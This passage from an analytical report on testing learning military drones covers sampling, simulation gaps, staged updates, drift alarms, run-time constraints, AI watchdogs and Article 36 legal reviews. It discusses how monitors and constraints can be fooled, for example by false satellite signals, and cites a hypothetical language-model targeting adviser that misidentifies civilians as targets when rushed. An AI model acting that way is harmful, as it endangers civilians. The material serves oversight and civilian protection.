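To estimate a failure rate, testers should draw scenarios at random from a description of expected use. Wiesbrock builds such a description for automatic trains. It lists the objects and conditions a train may meet, gives each a probability, and records how they depend on one another (snow is more likely in winter, for example). Software then draws test cases from it in realistic proportions. An army could do the same for a drone, but war is less predictable than train service, so many of the probabilities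 would be guesses. The army could update them with data from the front and reweight its earlier test results to match.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 10,000, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 trials. Automated searches target failures directly, for example by changing a scene step by step in ways that make the model less accurate. Ellis and colleagues mention the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which researchers have proposed for choosing test cases when there are too many to try them all.

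Language models can also help look for faults. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), one part of an automated system examined drone autopilot software and suggested flaws, and another wrote simulator tests for them. The system produced valid tests for 36 of 50 suspected flaws on the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. These figures measure how well the system writes tests, since a valid test may show that a suspected flaw isn't real. But if a few dozen suspected flaws take minutes to check, testers can follow up many more of them after each update.

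A search for failures cannot provide a failure rate, because testers deliberately pick difficult cases. A drone could fail 40 of 100 such tests and still fail only once in 10,000 ordinary flights. If a search finds no failures, testers may have searched the wrong cases. Testers therefore need both searches and random samples, and should keep the results separate.

Human opponents can find weaknesses that are not on any list. An army could give a group of soldiers netting, paint and old tyres, and allow them a week to make the drone attack the wrong vehicle. They could go beyond the ten factors with five values each, and they would adapt to the drone's behaviour as an enemy would. Their success would depend on their ingenuity and how much they knew about the drone. The group should also include people who know how civilians in the region live, because soldiers trying to hide a tank may never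 think to test a wedding convoy.

### How far simulation can replace field trials

A simulator running 100 copies of the drone's software at once could finish 300,000 one-minute trials in 50 hours, which would be impossible with real flights. It can also include crowds of civilians without endangering anyone. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes how developers of civilian drones commonly begin in simulation and move to the field in stages.

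A simulator cannot reveal faults whose causes it leaves out. Suppose a drone fails once in 1,000 real engagements, and 40% of these failures come from things the simulator lacks, such as dust on the lens or an unusual reflection. Engineers could fix every fault that appears in simulation and run a million simulated trials without a failure, and the drone would still fail about once in 2,500 real engagements. Leahy and colleagues point out that all testing against models has this problem, because engineers can't model parts of the surroundings they don't know about.

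*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes such gaps in tests of a robot arm meant to grasp debris in orbit. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where the arm should touch an object and how hard it should grip, and tested them in simulation and on a physical rig. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. Simulation can therefore be falsely reassuring, though this example does not show how large the problem would be in a weapon.

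Tests on recorded footage can mislead in the same way. The Avengers team could not have learned from high scores on roadside video that its early models would be of little use after the Russian columns left.

An army can measure the gap between simulator and range for its own weapon by running the same scenarios in both. Suppose testers fly 200 scenarios on a range and rebuild each in the simulator. In 8 of them the drone fails only on the range, and in 1 only in the simulator. If the drone were equally likely to fail in either setting, these nine disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Testers should then conclude that the simulator understates how often the drone fails. *Physical AI* recommends this kind of matched comparison because it can need fewer trials than two separate sets of tests. The comparison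 would not reveal a gap between the range and a real battle, though, and retraining can change the result, since a new model may rely on details that the simulator reproduces poorly.

Leahy and colleagues point out that proving a low accident rate from real use would require using an unverified system for a long time. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, say that simulated data is often inadequate for high-risk weapons and propose fielding them gradually. Armies would first approve only some of a weapon's functions, then give it more freedom as evidence accumulated. For example, a drone might at first attack only tanks in open country. The weapon could also record what it would have done in a real situation while a safety mechanism prevented it from firing. Such trials take place in realistic surroundings and kill no one, but somebody still has to establish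 what each target was.

### Testing module by module

Davidovic and Regan want testing to last from a weapon's design to its retirement. To keep this affordable, they propose a modular approach, with clear rules for which changes to the weapon, its training data, its use or its surroundings require which tests, and for when testers must start over. For example, if fleet retraining changes only the drone's recognition model, testers would repeat the recognition tests but not those of the engine or the warhead. Moving the drone from forest to desert would also require new recognition tests, even if its software stayed the same.

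A weapon can fail even if all its parts pass their tests, partly because the parts' small failure rates add up. If five parts each work 99% of the time, independently of one another, and the weapon needs all five, it works only 0.99^5, or about 95%, of the time.

Interactions can do more damage. In an invented example, a drone estimates its distance from a truck by how tall the truck looks, and a run-time constraint forbids attacks within 50 metres of any house on its map. After an update, the recogniser finds more trucks than before, but it includes the radio antenna in the outline, which makes each truck look 20% taller. The drone therefore calculates that a truck 300 metres away is 250 metres away. A house stands in the same direction, 310 metres from the drone. The real gap between truck and house is 10 metres, but the drone calculates 60 and attacks. The recogniser would have passed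 its test with a better score than before, and the distance formula and the constraint had not changed.

Davidovic and Regan anticipate this objection. They note that an AI-enabled weapon is often a chain of algorithms, each working on the output of the one before, and that testing them one at a time may not be possible or desirable. They want tests of different configurations, including operators with different kinds of training, so certifying each part separately would not be enough. In the example, a change to the recogniser should trigger new tests of everything that uses its output, including the decision to attack.

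Modular design reduces testing less than one might expect. Testers can skip the engine and the warhead, but retraining usually changes the recognition model, and nearly every decision about a target depends on it. Ellis and colleagues distinguish modular systems from "end-to-end" ones, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into actions. Any update to an end-to-end weapon could affect any of its behaviours. Tests of individual parts help explain why a weapon failed, but only trials of the whole weapon can measure the failure rate that matters to civilians.

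On-board learning makes the rules for retesting hard to write. Davidovic and Regan accept that each model it produces may in effect be "a new weapon", and ask for a clear statement of how much change should trigger new tests, but they do not set the level themselves. The experiment with the thermal drone detector showed that the size of the change to the parameters would be a poor measure. A change in behaviour would be a better trigger, but testers can detect it only by testing, so they would have to repeat at least some tests after every update.

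Leahy and colleagues consider whether an autonomous system could test itself by running new simulations after it learns something and warning its users if it has become less reliable. Engineers would then have to verify the software that does the checking.

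## How can testing continue while the weapon is in use?

If a weapon's model keeps changing, testers have to repeat their work for every new version. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on a series of American research workshops, concluded that assurance depends on context and is "not once and for all". Methods for testing AI in service are still immature. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report for NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues listed detecting drift and keeping records across scattered machines among the unsolved problems. They mostly had civilian AI in mind, which rarely has to operate under jamming.

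Civilian software companies commonly release updates in stages, and an army could do the same with a weapon. Suppose the army has 1,000 drones that recognise vehicles using version 7 of a model, and engineers have just trained version 8.

### One cycle of testing

The cycle starts with a record of what each drone detected and did, which should include the images, scores, model version, time, place and decision. The record should also cover decisions not to attack, because without them nobody can tell whether a new version has begun to attack vehicles that the old one ignored.

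In war, explosions and jamming destroy many of these records, and the surviving ones can mislead. Suppose that half of all engagements take place in open country, where 1% are wrongful and 60% of drones manage to transmit their images. The other half take place in towns, where 4% are wrongful and only 20% of drones get their images through. The true rate of wrongful engagements is 2.5%, but the records that arrive give

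(0.6 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.75%

The army can correct this figure if it knows where it sent every drone, but it can't correct for differences it doesn't know about.

Analysts then check whether the drones' errors or surroundings have changed. If they have, engineers retrain the model and run a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether anything that worked has broken. The test needs a set of labelled images that the training team never sees. Each important category needs its own pass mark, because an overall average would hide the new error if an update improved the recognition of most civilian vehicles but made the model mistake tractors for military vehicles.

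A computer can run a regression test quickly, even on thousands of stored images. The test would have revealed that the thermal detector could no longer find large drones. But the protected set goes out of date whenever the enemy changes its disguises, so people have to keep adding new images. The set also becomes less reliable if engineers use it to choose between versions. If they train 20 versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that version's lead will be luck, so they should hold back some images for a final check.

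Version 8 can then run on real missions without authority to fire, while version 7 makes the decisions. If the two versions examine 2,000 objects and disagree about 60, people can check those 60 first. They would still miss any mistakes that both versions make. The trial also can't fully show how version 8 would behave in control. If version 8 would have turned towards a farm, the footage from version 7's route may not include the farm. Small drones may lack the computing power to run both versions, in which case engineers have to run version 8 later on whatever footage came back.

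The army can next give version 8 to a few units, perhaps 5 platoons out of 100, in different kinds of terrain. A small release can reveal severe faults. If 20% of attacks are wrongful, 100 attacks will produce about 20 wrongful ones. Smaller faults are much harder to detect. The chance of at least one wrongful attack in 100 is 87% if the rate is 2% and 63% if the rate is 1%, so a single wrongful attack hardly helps to tell the two rates apart. The trial also puts people who live near those platoons at risk, which is a reason to complete the safer steps first.

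Finally, the army sends version 8 to every unit or goes back to version 7. It should decide beforehand which results would make it withdraw version 8, since commanders who like it may otherwise explain away its mistakes. An order to go back may not reach drones that have lost their link. As a safeguard, a drone could return to version 7, or stop attacking, unless it receives a renewal for version 8 within 72 hours. This could leave an isolated unit without working drones when it needs them most. Going back also restores old weaknesses, such as failing to recognise the disguise that prompted the update.

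In the earlier example of an enemy that changed its disguise every 14 days, testers had only two days for each update. That is enough for a regression test, but usually not for a trial release that produces useful statistics.

Goodman and colleagues automated part of this cycle in their 2023 framework for the US Navy. Each model had an active set of parameters, which kept learning, and a reserved set, which changed only if the new parameters met safety and performance standards and the old ones did not. If the operators chose to maximise performance, the old parameters only had to perform worse than the new ones. A human supervisor also had to approve the change, unless the operators switched off this requirement.

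A separate monitor compared the system's behaviour with its requirements and used a stored test set to check for forgetting. It could alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. In the experiment with slowly rotating digits, the monitor raised an alarm for systems that adapted slowly or not at all, because their confidence had dropped. The design also included parts to predict and certify future behaviour, but the team left experiments on these for later.

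Choosing when to require human approval would be difficult for a weapon that learns on board. If the communications link is down, nobody can approve new parameters, so the weapon must either use them without approval or stop adapting. But the main reason for wanting on-board learning is that the weapon can keep adapting without a link.

### Noticing that the error rate has doubled

Suppose that tests put a drone's rate of wrongful engagements at 1%, and analysts want to know if it has risen to 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 1%, and want an 80% chance of an alarm if it has doubled. (The second figure is called the power of the test.) The number of engagements they need is approximately

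n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives

n = [(0.1637 + 0.1178) / 0.01]² ≈ 792

The analysts therefore need about 800 engagements, each checked against independently established facts about what the target was (ground truth). They would expect about 8 wrongful engagements at the old rate and about 16 at the new one. If they raise the alarm at 13 or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% and the chance of detecting the increase (the power) is about 81%. They can't set the false-alarm chance to exactly 5% because wrongful engagements come in whole numbers.

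Larger changes are easier to detect. Fewer than 100 checked engagements are enough to notice a rise from 1% to 5%, but noticing a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000. A doubling of risk therefore takes longer to detect in a safer weapon.

Suppose a fleet carries out 50 engagements a day and investigators establish the facts for one in five. They will need 80 days to check 800, and in that time the fleet will carry out 4,000. If the rate of wrongful engagements has doubled, about 80 of those will be wrongful instead of 40, so the army would find out only after about 40 additional wrongful attacks. If it had released a new version every two weeks, the 800 engagements would also be spread over five or six versions. With on-board learning, each drone would need its own 800 checked engagements, or 80,000 for a fleet of 100.

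Analysts will naturally want to look at the results before the 80 days are over, but each extra look is another opportunity for a false alarm. If they test each day's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

Testing the growing total every day also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%, though by less than testing each day's results separately, because each total includes the previous results. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each may have only a 0.17% chance of a false alarm. The correction keeps the overall chance below 5%, but makes each test less likely to detect a real change.

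A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed for continuous use. It keeps a running score of how far the errors exceed the expected rate:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − p₀ − δ)

S_t is the score after engagement t, and x_t is 1 if that engagement was wrongful and 0 if it was not. The expected error rate is p₀, and δ is a small allowance for normal variation. Analysts raise an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen level.

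With p₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, each wrongful engagement raises the score by 0.985 and each rightful one lowers it by 0.015. Suppose the alarm level is 4 and engagements 10, 30, 45, 80 and 95 are wrongful. The score after engagement 95 is 3.71. If engagement 110 is also wrongful, the score reaches 4.485 and sets off the alarm. If only every hundredth engagement is wrongful, the score falls back to zero before each new one. Because the score can't drop below zero, a long good record doesn't hide a recent deterioration.

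A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. At a level of 4, a false alarm occurs about once every 6,000 checked engagements if the rate stays at 1%. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about 560 checked engagements on average, and if it rises to 5%, after about 120. At a level of 5, false alarms fall to about one every 14,000 checked engagements, but detecting a doubling takes about 750 checked engagements. The CUSUM needs the same ground truth as the single test, so if investigators take three weeks to establish that a target was civilian, the alarm will come at least three weeks late.

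### Why ground truth is scarce after a strike

A strike often destroys the evidence of what its target was, and the army that carried it out may not control the ground, so its investigators can miss a great deal. After the 2017 battle for Raqqa in Syria, the US military concluded that its airstrikes and artillery had probably killed 178 civilians. Investigators from Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars, who often worked in the city itself, identified 744 civilians whose deaths they attributed to US strikes, according to *Civilian Casualties*, an article on a study by the think tank RAND. The Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently reposted the article.

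The military's count of deaths in Raqqa was about a quarter of the outside investigators' count. If an army found only a quarter of its wrongful engagements, a true rate of 2% would look like 0.5%, and a drone that had become twice as dangerous would seem safer than before. The Raqqa figures can't be used to correct a drone's error rate, because they count deaths rather than mistaken targets and because people chose the targets. But they show that an official count can be far too low even with extensive aerial surveillance.

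Poor record-keeping contributes to the problem. In RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), an American officer says data is missing but cannot say how much. Commands kept their data on separate spreadsheets. In one case the damage assessment was on a classified network that the reviewing officials couldn't use, and in another an official had to fly to another country to watch the video. *Mistakes in War* lists other reasons investigations fail, including inadequate video, incomplete strike logs and units that investigate themselves.

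An army can use its investigators better by choosing some strikes at random and examining them thoroughly. If it investigates only strikes that led to complaints, it will miss those where nobody survived to complain. Investigators may still be unable to reach randomly chosen sites in enemy territory, but they can visit some of them later if the front moves.

Engineers can't measure accuracy without correct labels, so they often monitor substitutes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, found much less on monitoring without labels than its importance would suggest. It made up 2.5% of the monitoring goals in the review, compared with 18.8% for detecting a decline in performance. The table shows what some substitutes would measure in a drone.

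| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the training images | New terrain, weather or vehicles | Mistakes about familiar-looking objects |
| The model's confidence | Objects that the model finds hard to classify | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Objects that the models classify differently | Mistakes that the models share |
| Attacks stopped by operators | Mistakes that an operator noticed in time | Mistakes that nobody noticed, and all attacks without an operator |
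| Strike video | What the drone hit and how it looked | Who was inside, and often whether the target was military |

Substitutes can also produce many false alarms. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five detectors on a 30-day stream of census data in which nothing changed. One of them, the population stability index, is common in industry. It divides the values into ranges and compares the share in each range with the share in the original data. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. A drone unit that recovers only a few dozen images a day would have to choose another detector or combine several days' images.

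The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected large changes on up to 90% of the days they were present. A third detector also raised few false alarms but missed almost all the changes. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same number with and without it, so the experiment is weak evidence for that benefit.

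Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for models that keep updating themselves without labels. It goes off when

L_t > U + ε

L_t is a cautiously low estimate of the average error rate so far, U is a cautiously high estimate of the rate in the original tests, and ε is the increase that users will tolerate. L_t is calculated so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a fixed limit (20% in the experiments), however often people check.

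Without labels, the researchers had to infer errors from the model's uncertainty, which they defined as 1 minus its highest score for any class. They used 1,000 labelled images to find the uncertainty threshold that best separated mistakes from correct answers, and recalculated it after every update. The alarm did not go off when the images stayed the same, but it went off in fewer than 25 steps when the researchers severely corrupted them. It also went off when a model had collapsed and assigned every image to the same class.

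The alarm failed on models that adapted only their final layer, until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a different measure. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how well the chosen measure tracks real errors, which can only be checked with labelled data from actual use. Schirmer and colleagues warn that the alarm may come too late where a late warning does much more harm than a false one, as is true of most weapons. Their usual tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow a drone's rate of wrongful engagements to rise from 1% to 6%.

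*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead relies on disagreement between models and is designed to ignore harmless changes. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rates varied noticeably from run to run. An army can use such alarms to decide which drones to examine first, but it still has to check strikes to find out how often the drones attack the wrong target.

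### Run-time constraints and watchdogs

An alarm usually comes after several mistakes, but a run-time constraint can prevent an attack. For example, it can forbid attacks outside a mapped area, after a set time or beyond a maximum number. These rules need only a position, a clock and a counter, so engineers can test them much more thoroughly than a learned model, and they stay the same when the model changes.

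The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments, has a constraint system dating from the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controls, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human pilot. Engineers left this system unchanged when they installed AI. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, says every flight test so far has therefore been no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

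A strike drone has no pilot to take over, so designers must decide what it does after a constraint blocks an attack. It might fly home, circle or land, and any of these could endanger somebody. Simple constraints can also fail if the enemy interferes with their inputs. If false satellite signals shift a drone's calculated position by 700 metres, it may attack a village 500 metres outside its permitted area. Designers can add a safety margin, or make the drone hold its fire when its position is uncertain, but the enemy could then protect its vehicles by jamming the satellite signals.

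A constraint works well if it refers to something the weapon can measure. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with monitors that checked requirements on measurable things such as grip force. The monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced.

No sensor directly measures whether someone is a civilian, which makes a rule against attacking civilians hard to enforce. If a drone's recogniser misses 5% of the civilians near a target, a rule that relies on its output will miss the same 5%. If a heat detector were added that missed 10% of people, independently of the recogniser, the two together would miss 0.5%. In practice they would often fail together, for example when a wall hides someone from both. A heat detector also can't tell a civilian from a soldier. An army could avoid having to make that distinction by forbidding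 attacks whenever the detector finds anyone near the target, but this would prevent many lawful attacks, and people the detector missed would still be in danger.

*Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) proposes AI "watchdogs" that would observe the information entering an autonomous system and the actions it proposed, without access to its internal workings. Each watchdog would check these actions against technical, legal and ethical rules, and could block an action or shut the system down. It would also test the system's responses to invented scenarios, without passing those responses on to the system's motors or weapons. Another AI, called a shepherd, would direct the watchdogs towards behaviour they had not yet explored.

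The watchdogs would have to keep searching, because the system's behaviour can change each time it learns. Abbass and colleagues expected the watchdogs to learn too, but slowly and cautiously, so that people could still verify them.

They did not build or test the system, and they acknowledged serious problems. Finding an input that produces a given bad behaviour may be computationally intractable. A new watchdog needs time to learn how the system it guards behaves, and would have to restrict that system severely in the meantime. It may also miss a series of actions that are harmless individually but harmful together, and a human supervisor could be too slow to help.

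Abbass and colleagues argue that the overall system acts ethically because the watchdogs evaluate the ethical consequences of decisions. This holds only if the watchdogs judge those consequences correctly. A watchdog can enforce a speed limit without being smarter than the system it guards, but to stop an attack on a delivery van that looks military, it must recognise the van better than the weapon does, or at least make different mistakes. The proposal gives watchdogs their own perception, but they would still depend on the weapon's sensors if they received the same camera images.

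### Flight tests of combat AI

The X-62A also provides the best-documented example of engineers repeatedly changing combat AI and retesting it. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports that developers first uploaded AI agents to the aircraft in December 2022. The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the AI flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

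The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over these flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That averages about 4,800 lines per flight, though the figure doesn't show how many of the changes involved retraining. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, says that engineers could switch algorithms on board in minutes, and that pilots several times completed tests for two programmes within hours of each other.

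One change shows how the cycle worked. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's own account, says that pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the AI flew more precisely and safely in later tests. These engineers had a major advantage over developers of strike drones because an expert on board could tell them what had gone wrong.

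The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging but limited evidence about how often the AI would fail. Even 21 flights without a failure by an unchanged aircraft would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 13%, and the software in these tests kept changing. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

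Later tests were faster and somewhat more realistic. In the Have Remy project, Lockheed Martin trained an AI to evade missiles using billions of simulated missions, and student test pilots then tried it in flight at more than 100 test points. The company says that engineers developed and tested updates within hours. They also used algorithms to monitor how closely the AI's real flying matched its performance in simulation. However, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the team alternated between flying and retraining or went through the stages only once.

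In April 2026, the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*. A parallel project tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits their users set. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the ground tests for both projects took less than three months. Three months is quick for a fighter aircraft but much longer than the two days in the example of changing disguises.

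Sweden has tested how combat AI performs when it loses information. In June 2025, Saab and Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter against another Gripen. They varied the speeds and distances and removed the data the aircraft normally receives from command and control. Defence Industry Europe's *Saab and Helsing achieve breakthrough in AI integration* says the team planned to analyse the results and train Centaur further before the next flights.

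In all these programmes, people changed the AI between flights, so the tests are evidence about successive software releases rather than on-board learning. The testers also knew what the other aircraft was. The published results cover manoeuvring, evasion and interception, but not how often the AI mistook civilians for targets.

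## When does a weapon that has changed need a new legal review?

Tests can show how a changed weapon behaves, but lawyers still have to decide whether a state's forces may use it. Article 36 requires a legal review of every "new" weapon, though the treaty doesn't define "new".

### What Article 36 demands

The duty to review covers weapons, other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and ways of using either. It begins when a state first studies a weapon and continues until the state adopts it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) explains that reviewers must compare the weapon's normal or expected use with all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. They don't have to consider every possible misuse.

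A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, because the law may forbid its use only in some circumstances. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer could approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist for its use.

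A state that buys a weapon must review it independently, whatever the manufacturer or selling state says about its legality. If a foreign supplier sends updates, the buyer should have the same duty for any update that makes it a new weapon.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined Additional Protocol I. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. States usually keep reviews confidential, so others may also carry them out, but many parties probably ignore the duty.

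Among states outside the protocol, only the United States and Israel are known to review weapons. The United States has done so since 1974 as a matter of policy, and denies that customary law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that every state has a duty to review weapons, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for international humanitarian law. Buchan accepts that this obligation implies a review before fielding, but a narrower one than Article 36 requires, because it could start later and would cover only humanitarian law.

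### Why learning makes reviews harder

Legal reviews have traditionally examined a weapon's built-in properties. According to the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A rifle can pass all three tests even though a soldier might later shoot a civilian with it. Targeting law governs the decision to shoot, and the soldier and the commander must obey it.

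A drone that selects its own targets does some of the work that targeting law assigns to people, so reviewers must also ask whether it does this well enough for its users to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. McFarland and Assaad point out that there is no agreed standard even for humans. An international tribunal required "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty", and neither phrase translates into an error rate. Some experts want a machine to do at least as well as a trained operator, which testers could measure by giving both the same images.

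A learning weapon must meet the chosen standard before its first use and continue to meet it as it changes. To settle everything in advance, lawyers would have to foresee everything the drone might encounter, work out how its software would respond, and decide whether each result was lawful. McFarland and Assaad doubt that this is possible for any but the most tightly limited systems. Their doubt seems justified, because testers couldn't try every scenario even with a frozen model.

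### McFarland and Assaad's argument

Many lawyers therefore want to repeat reviews while a weapon is in service. McFarland and Assaad conclude that Article 36 allows this under certain conditions. Their argument has five steps.

1. Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, so a review must come before the use it assesses.
2. A modified weapon can count as new. States known to conduct reviews generally accept this, and it shouldn't matter whether an engineer or the weapon's own software made the change.
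3. If a drone learns a new behaviour in May and lawyers first examine it in June, the drone may have fought for weeks in a way that nobody had reviewed.
4. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review.
5. Reviewers can be confident about future behaviour only if the weapon has learning limits, and these limits must match the review schedule.

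If a state meets these conditions, its reviews together satisfy Article 36.

A drone's attack threshold provides a simple invented example. Suppose the drone attacks only if its score for "military" reaches 0.90, and it can lower this threshold by at most 0.005 a day as it learns. Reviewers have found its use lawful at any threshold down to 0.80. The next review must take place within

T = (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.005 = 20 days

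If the reviewers can come only every 60 days, the designers must slow the learning to about 0.0017 a day.

A recognition model is harder to limit than a threshold, which is a single number. The model may have millions of parameters, and limiting how far they move doesn't reliably limit what the model does, as the thermal drone detector showed. A run-time constraint can limit only what a drone can measure. Designers can't yet guarantee that a recogniser which adapts on board for 20 days won't start to mistake tractors for military vehicles. Reviewers of such a weapon would therefore have little basis for the confidence that the fourth step requires.

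Fleet retraining fits the argument much better because the model can't change between releases. Lawyers can examine each version before its release, so they don't have to predict what it will learn.

### Three changes

McFarland and Assaad require a new review if learning changes the kind of risk a weapon poses to civilians or increases that risk. People must then judge again whether the state is taking all feasible precautions in its choice of weapons and methods. McFarland and Assaad see no need for a new review if the weapon becomes better at pursuing a fixed goal and the risk of unlawful behaviour does not rise.

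Suppose a drone learns to aim ahead of moving vehicles. If it attacks the same vehicles in the same places and misses less often, it needs no new review. But better aim might also lead it to attempt shots that it used to decline. Say it used to take all its shots in open country and miss 20 of every 100. It now misses only 5 of every 100, but takes 40 of every 100 on busy roads. About 2 misses per 100 shots will now land in traffic, where none did before. The drone misses less often overall, but it endangers people it did not endanger before, so lawyers should review it again.

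The need for a new review is clearer when the drone learns to fire closer to civilians. If the original reviewers assumed that it would never attack within 200 metres of civilians, and it learns to attack at 120 metres, it needs a new review even if it destroys more tanks.

A weapon that learns to recognise a new class of vehicle will usually need a review too. A drone that learns to attack pickup trucks carrying machine guns may begin to attack farmers' pickups, which it used to ignore. Learning to recognise a tank with tyres on it is different, because the drone was already approved to attack tanks and few civilian vehicles look like that. If a regression test shows that the drone has become no more likely to attack any kind of civilian object, the update is an improvement that adds no legal risk.

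The test is harder to apply when an update helps some civilians and endangers others, as in the earlier tractor example. McFarland and Assaad do not say whether reviewers should add up the risks. It would be safer to require a review whenever the risk to any recognisable group rises, because the average risk could fall even while one group faces a serious new danger.

### How much change is enough?

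States set different conditions for a new review. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and Australia does so after adaptations and modifications. The US Army requires a new legal opinion if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. A separate American policy on autonomous weapons also covers substantial changes in algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures, as Kwik notes. Under that policy, an enemy's new disguise could trigger a review even if the weapon stayed the same.

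Buchan would require a new review only after a "material change", such as letting software that defends a state's networks pursue attackers into their own networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not count. Buchan therefore rejects the view, held by Australia and some scholars, that AI weapons need continuous legal review.

This would spare lawyers from examining every small update. But someone has to test a learning weapon to find out whether a change is material, so the monitoring that prompts a legal review has to be continuous even if the reviews are occasional.

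Pump Court Chambers, a set of barristers, advises manufacturers that a software update affecting how a system selects or engages targets can make the system a new weapon in law, but that the threshold for this is unsettled. It recommends logging the changes in each version and delivering test evidence with every update. A lawyer could then focus on the parts of the weapon that the update affected.

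### When only the knowledge changes

Rules that require a new review only when a weapon is modified miss flaws that were present from the start but discovered later. The model's dangerous reaction to a clothing pattern in Kwik's Drone case was such a flaw, so most rules on repeat reviews would not have applied.

Kwik proposes a remedy called Iterative Assessment. The authority that approves weapons carries out one part of it, Iterative Review. Reviewers treat their findings as provisional and keep revising them after the weapon enters service. They also collect data from the field without waiting for complaints. Kwik compares this with practice in commercial software and drug certification.

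After the deaths in the Drone case, the reviewers would probably not ban the drones, because the fault was rare. They might instead forbid their use in regions where people commonly wear such clothing. In another hypothetical case, an AI adviser based on a language model helps officers choose targets. When hurried officers phrase their questions urgently, it favours speed over accuracy and identifies civilians as targets. Kwik thinks reviewers could reasonably withdraw approval for this system. If the model can infer urgency, it may also respond to anger or desperation in ways nobody has tested.

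Revising an approval would probably take longer than the month in which the drones killed civilians. The other part of the framework, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, therefore relies on commanders, who use reconnaissance to monitor what their weapons do to civilians and share reports with neighbouring units and headquarters. If the reports show a danger, commanders restrict the weapon or stop using it without waiting for the reviewers.

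NATO's six-phase targeting cycle already ends with an assessment of the results, but Kwik finds that armies mostly use such assessments to see whether they achieved their military aim. They often don't examine the harm to civilians.

Kwik presents Iterative Assessment as best practice and says it is not a binding legal duty. Article 36 refers to studying, developing, acquiring and adopting a weapon, and a duty to keep reviewing the weapon afterwards is hard to derive from those words. Kwik is more confident that once commanders know of a danger, the existing duty to take precautions requires them to act, even if no law clearly required the army to build the reporting system that warned them.

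McFarland and Assaad reach a more favourable conclusion about repeat reviews, partly because they consider a weapon that has changed. States that treat modified weapons as new already have a reason to review it. That reason does not apply to the drones in Kwik's example, which had not changed.

### Keeping up with fast updates

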